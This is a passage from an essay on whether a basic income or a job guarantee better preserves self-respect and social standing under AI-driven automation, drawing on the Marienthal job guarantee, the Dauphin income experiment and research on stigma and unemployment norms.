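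Kasy and Lehner conclude that basic income and job guarantees suit different people. They think most people would benefit from the security and freedom of cash, while the long-term unemployed may need a job more. A recent job guarantee in Marienthal improved the structure of participants' days and their social contact. Their conclusion fits the evidence from today's economy, but under near-full automation nearly everybody would be long-term unemployed, and it isn't clear that they would resemble today's long-term unemployed.

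Susskind points out that researchers have studied the link between work and meaning in societies that put work at the centre of adult life, so the link might not hold if most adults had no job. People might then find meaning in whatever they did instead. Nearly everyone in the Rohingya camp was out of work, and joblessness still hurt. But these men had grown up expecting to support their families, and 72% of the cash group had worked in Myanmar. A boy who grew up where no father had a job might not feel less valuable to his family for lacking one.

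A better test would give every adult in several towns in a rich country a secure income large enough to live on. Some towns would get only the money. In a second group, residents could also have a part-time job, and in a third they could join unpaid activities with a timetable, colleagues and a useful result, such as a repair workshop or a rota for visiting old people. The trial would have to last long enough for habits and expectations to change, and even then most people elsewhere would still be working. At the rate paid in the German trial, paying 5,000 adults for ten years would cost 720 million euros, compared with 4.6 million for that trial.

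The unpaid activities would be the most informative part, because no experiment described here separates the effect of having a job from the effect of doing something useful with other people. If residents who joined the workshop did as well as those with jobs, a government could provide most of what people now get from employment without employing them. If the jobs helped but the workshop didn't, the government would have a good reason to create jobs, and it could still pay everyone the basic income.

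## Respect, stigma and standing without a job

A town that lost its last employer could give every former worker a good income, along with regular hours and company in a repair workshop. Some might still dread being asked at a party what they do, because they would lack social standing, the regard others have for a person as a member of society. Governments can't hand out respect directly, but they decide who may claim a payment and what claimants must do or admit to get it. These rules affect how recipients see themselves and how their neighbours see them.

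### Self-respect as a matter of justice

John Rawls thought self-respect was perhaps the most important primary good. He defined self-respect as a person's sense that her plans are worthwhile and her confidence that she can carry them out. Without it, even someone with money and freedom may see no point in doing anything. A government can't distribute self-respect itself, so Rawls included its "social bases" among the goods that justice covers, meaning the public conditions that help people respect themselves, such as equal rights.

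The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon uses this idea to argue for an unconditional basic income. She treats income and wealth as a social basis of self-respect, and argues that an unconditional income would give the worst-off group the largest possible share of that basis. The lack of conditions matters because, as Wolff argues, claimants who must prove they can't find work are in effect proving that they are failures.

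McKinnon considers reciprocity the most important objection that Rawls's followers could raise against basic income. She doubts it succeeds. Even if it does, she thinks it gives them too little reason to abandon basic income, since the alternatives are hard to put into practice. For example, officials would have trouble checking who qualified for Atkinson's participation income.

Another objection is that money people haven't earned may not bring them respect. If a man's neighbours despise anyone who lives on public money, a larger cheque won't change their minds, and he may agree with them. Rawls himself came to think that a just society should act as employer of last resort, because people without the chance of meaningful work lose their self-respect and their sense of belonging. Concern for self-respect can therefore support either a basic income or a job guarantee, depending largely on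 how each affects people's standing in practice.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service of Lower Austria ran a programme offering jobs to all long-term unemployed residents of Gramatneusiedl. The municipality includes Marienthal, where Jahoda and her colleagues had studied mass unemployment ninety years earlier. Kasy and Lehner (2025), who helped design the programme, evaluate it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

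Residents qualified after nine months without work, and 112 people did so during the programme. They first had to attend about eight weeks of training and counselling or risk losing their benefits. Taking a job afterwards was voluntary, but everyone who received an offer accepted it. Of the 112 people, 45 worked for a new social enterprise, 22 worked for ordinary employers who received a wage subsidy, and 13 found ordinary jobs without a subsidy.

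The enterprise paid the minimum wage for each occupation, around 1,500 euros a month for full-time work in 2020, and adapted jobs to people's health and family duties. It employed carpenters, tailors and gardeners, among others, and participants could propose their own projects. Werner V., who was 60 and had sent more than 600 job applications in three years, documented Marienthal's history for the local museum.

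For the experiment, Kasy and Lehner paired the 62 people who qualified at the start by age, sex, education, health and similar characteristics, then randomly chose one of each pair to begin four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the first had been in work since December and the second had only just begun training. All the scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

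| Outcome | In work | Waiting for work | Difference | Probability of so large a gain by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social recognition | 0.753 | 0.615 | 0.138 | 3% |
| Social contact | 0.654 | 0.569 | 0.085 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.616 | 0.553 | 0.063 | 16% |
| Wellbeing | 0.732 | 0.584 | 0.148 | 3% |
| Social status | 0.590 | 0.604 | −0.013 | 61% |

People in work had also met about nine new people in the past month, compared with four in the waiting group.

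These estimates are rough because only 21 or 22 people in each group answered the questions. The probabilities count only gains. Including losses of the same size would roughly double the probabilities, and the result for recognition would no longer meet the usual 5% standard. Kasy and Lehner list purpose among the large improvements in their conclusion, but the gain in purpose in this comparison could easily be due to chance.

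The recognition score is based on two statements, one about being important to one's friends and one about whether friends value one's company. A better score is welcome, but it means that workers felt more valued by their friends, which isn't the same as having standing in the town. The questions on purpose come closer to measuring standing, since they cover whether people feel that they are a valuable part of society.

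The results for social status are the most surprising. People placed themselves on a ladder from the bottom to the top of society, and said how their status had changed in the past six months and how they expected it to change. Those in work scored no higher than those still waiting for the programme, but those waiting scored about 0.115 higher than long-term unemployed people in similar towns without a guarantee. A year later, when the programme had reached both groups, participants scored 0.132 higher than the unemployed people in the other towns.

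Most of the gain in status apparently came before the job began. Kasy and Lehner attribute this to anticipation, which is plausible because one of the three questions is about the future, and a person who has been promised a job has good reason to expect her status to rise. However, the comparison between towns is less reliable than the one between the two groups, because only about a third of the people approached in the other towns replied.

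Participants also had more money. In the first survey, those in work had about 1,280 euros a month and those waiting had about 890. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from having a job rather than the extra money. The experiment with Rohingya refugees separated work from pay, but its participants were much poorer and lived in a camp.

The guarantee was cheap. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity puts its public cost at about 220 euros per participant a month, net of saved benefits, taxes and the enterprise's revenue. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), the version accepted by a journal, puts it at 237 euros and estimates that participants' income rose by 102 euros. Long-term unemployment in the municipality almost disappeared, and the researchers found no sign that the new jobs had displaced existing ones.

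### When a machine could do the job

Anyone in Gramatneusiedl could know that the employment service had created these jobs for people who couldn't find work, and participants still seem to have benefited. But the work was also useful, since somebody wanted the furniture repaired and the museum had nobody else to sort its records. Sociologists at the University of Vienna interviewed participants and concluded that the benefits depended on the work being purposeful and suited to each person's health and circumstances.

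If a robot could restore a chair overnight for five euros, while a carpenter in the programme needed two days, a customer who chose the carpenter would be doing him a favour, and he would know it. His job would no longer show his neighbours that anyone needs his work, only that the town thinks he needs a job. A prize given to every child has the same weakness, because it stops pleasing the children once they realise that everyone gets one.

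People still admire human skill at things machines do better. Human chess champions have fans, even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. But those fans admire exceptional ability, and a job guarantee has to work for people of ordinary ability. The experiments on effort suggest that many neighbours would at least think well of the carpenter's character for turning up every day. Their respect would have some value, though he might prefer that they wanted the chair he made.

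Other jobs in the programme would keep more of their value. Some participants helped elderly residents with everyday tasks. If an old woman looks forward to a man from the village weeding her garden and staying for coffee, his visit would still matter to her even if a robot could weed faster. A guarantee made up of such jobs could still give people standing even if machines could do the tasks. But there might not be enough of these jobs for everyone, and some people would be bad at them.

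Guaranteed jobs would also carry less stigma if everyone took a turn. Almost anyone can be a juror, but people don't look down on jurors for that, since jury service doesn't mark a person as needing help. The Marienthal jobs did, because they were only for people who had been unemployed for nine months. A few months of community work for every adult would not, even if some of the work was unnecessary. But people's standing would then come from a shared civic duty, and their income would not need to depend on it.

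### Cash without shame

People can also receive money without losing standing, at least in some conditions. In *More Normal than Welfare*, Calnitsky (2016) studies participants' accounts of the 1970s experiment in Manitoba. In the town of Dauphin, any household could claim payments if its income fell low enough. A family of four with no earnings could receive the equivalent of 19,500 Canadian dollars a year in 2014 prices, and the payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar a family earned. About a fifth of people in the town and the surrounding district received payments at some point.

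In August 1976, 407 heads of participating households filled in a questionnaire about their lives in the community. Calnitsky concludes that taking part produced no social stigma, even though most respondents refused to consider going on welfare. One man, who described welfare as "accepting something for nothing", joined the experiment because it might benefit him one day. Asked why they joined, 44% mentioned needing money or help, 12% wanted to assist the research, and 8% said somebody had asked them to.

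Calnitsky thinks the design explains the difference. The experiment applied the same rules to low-paid workers, unemployed people and people too ill to work, so claiming money didn't put anyone in a separate class. Participants posted a monthly income statement and received a cheque. People on welfare normally had to collect their payments in person, and caseworkers could investigate their finances and visit their homes without warning. Officials also presented the experiment as a scientific test that might help all Canadians.

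That last feature limits how far the result applies to a permanent programme. A man who disliked taking public money could tell himself and others that he was helping with research, which he could not say of a basic income in its twentieth year. The questionnaire also went only to participants, so it missed any residents who were too embarrassed to join. Many participants also had jobs. Dauphin shows that topping up a low income need not be shameful, but it is weaker evidence about living entirely on a public payment.

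More recent American evidence suggests that wide eligibility reduces stigma, while unrestricted cash slightly increases it. In *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026) showed 4,000 people pairs of invented programmes and asked which carried more stigma. People were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to pick a programme if its income limit for a family of three was $10,000 a year rather than $58,000. They were about 2 points less likely to say they would be ashamed to use a programme if it provided goods or services instead of unrestricted cash. A basic income gives unrestricted cash to everyone, so on these figures the net effect would probably be less stigma.

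In another study by Lasky-Fink and her colleagues, programmes for people on low incomes carried 0.31 to 0.74 standard deviations more stigma than Social Security, the American public pension. The researchers describe Social Security as universal, but most retired Americans qualify for it because they or a spouse worked and paid into it. They may feel no shame because they believe they earned it, so the result may be less encouraging for a UBI than the word "universal" suggests.

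Kasy and Lehner argue, in their paper for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, that universal payments avoid stigma because a payment everyone receives can't be a sign of personal failure. This is true of the payment itself, but neighbours can still see who goes to work. Where most adults have jobs, the stigma could move from claiming benefits to having no other income.

### Whom the public thinks deserving

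The sociologist Wim van Oorschot identified five criteria that people use to judge which groups most deserve help. In European surveys, people usually rank the old as most deserving, then sick and disabled people, then the unemployed, then immigrants. The table applies his criteria to two people who have no job because of AI: a translator who lost hers after twenty years, and a young man who grew up after most jobs had gone.

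| Criterion | The public favours people who | Translator | Young man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Could not have avoided their situation | Strong claim, unless people think she should have retrained | Strong claim |
| Attitude | Seem grateful and cooperative | Depends on how she behaves | Depends on how he behaves |
| Reciprocity | Have contributed or are likely to | Strong claim, after twenty years of work and taxes | Weak claim, unless unpaid contributions count |
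| Identity | Seem like "one of us" | Stronger if others fear losing their own jobs | Strong claim if most people live as he does |
| Need | Have little to live on | Depends on her savings | Strong claim if he owns nothing |

Automation should make jobless people look more deserving on most of these criteria. The exception is reciprocity, on which each generation would have a weaker claim than the last. If the public kept using this criterion, it might support the translator generously and resent the young man, although he had even less choice about working than she did.

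Judging whether people deserve support by their attitude is troubling for anyone who cares about self-respect. A person whose income depends on seeming grateful is not on equal terms with the people who pay it. If the money is instead his share of inherited knowledge or natural resources, he has no more reason to be grateful for it than a shareholder has for a dividend. The public may not accept that reasoning, but the government's choice of what to call the payment and what to tax to fund it could make some difference.

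Warnings about AI have so far done little to change Americans' views on policy. A survey experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, summarised in National Affairs' *real work*, gave 2,440 American adults either no forecast or a forecast that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of a UBI, limits on automation or money for retraining. The experiment tested forecasts, and people may react differently once a neighbour loses her job. It also measured support for policies, and a voter can support a payment while looking down on the people who live on it.

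### Unemployment where it is common

People may feel less ashamed of being unemployed when unemployment is common around them. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, Clark (2003) used seven rounds of a British survey that followed the same people over time. Unemployed people had higher wellbeing when more people in their region were unemployed, or when their partner or others in their household were. This pattern was far stronger among men, and it held after Clark controlled for lasting differences between individuals.

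Unemployment hurts less when someone else in the household is also out of work, or when regional unemployment is high. If it hurt only because of lost income and poor prospects, it should hurt more in these cases, because a second person out of work makes a household poorer and high regional unemployment makes it harder to find another job. Clark's explanation is that most people feel they ought to work, and that breaking this norm hurts less when others break it too.

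Some of the pattern may have simpler causes. A man whose wife is also at home has company during the day. Someone who loses his job when half the people on his street do has less reason to blame himself, even if he still believes everybody should work.

The effect is also limited. *Do local unemployment rates modify the effect of individual labour market status* (2013) used the same British survey for 1991 to 2008. Living in an area of high unemployment gave unemployed people some protection against distress, but they remained substantially more distressed than people with secure jobs. Research elsewhere has produced mixed results. No British region in those years came close to having nine in ten adults without a job, so nobody knows whether the rest of the gap would close at that level.

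Marienthal in 1932 came closer to widespread joblessness, and the case is discouraging. Having many unemployed neighbours didn't stop the villagers from sinking into idleness. But they had also lost most of their income, and they had lived by the mill's timetable for as long as they could remember. Beliefs about work learned in childhood are unlikely to disappear within a few years of a factory closing.

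### Retiring from unemployment

When long-term unemployed people reach pension age, the norm that people should work stops applying to them and little else changes. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied such people in German survey data in 2014. Their income changed little when they retired, but they became clearly more satisfied with their lives. People who retired from a job showed no similar gain. The economists attribute the difference to a change of identity, because society expects unemployed people to work but doesn't expect pensioners to.

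Moving from unemployment to retirement probably didn't change these people's days much. Paul and colleagues found that retired people had only slightly more of the benefits on Jahoda's list, such as company and a timetable, than unemployed people did.

But he gained more than a new name for his situation. He no longer had to apply for jobs, answer to the employment office or worry that it might cut his benefit. That relief could explain some of the improvement, and an unconditional income would bring it too. A less hopeful possibility is that people respect pensioners because they assume pensioners have already done their share. If so, a man of 67 could have a clear conscience about not working while a man of 25 on the same income did not.

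The British and German findings suggest that part of the harm of unemployment comes from breaking a norm, though they don't show how large that part is. Norms about work vary. Two centuries ago, an English gentleman could lose standing by taking a paid job. Within living memory, many married women in rich countries had no wage and felt no shame about it, although this often left them dependent on their husbands. Clark's stronger result for men fits that history, since men were the ones expected to earn.

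If hardly anyone worked, not having a job might become like not having a doctorate, which few people today see as a personal failure. The people who still had jobs might have more prestige than workers do now. Rawls's concern for self-respect wouldn't rule that out, any more than it rules out admiring surgeons. Anderson would have reason to object only if those workers could use their position to control everyone else.

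The years before that could be worse for people's standing. If AI displaced one worker in five, most of the other four would probably still think that everybody should work. Clark found that the people who suffered most on becoming unemployed were less likely to stay unemployed, perhaps because shame drove them to look harder. But where there are no jobs to find, the shame only does harm. A programme like Marienthal's would be most valuable in those years, because people would still respect a job and there would still be plenty of useful work that machines couldn't do.
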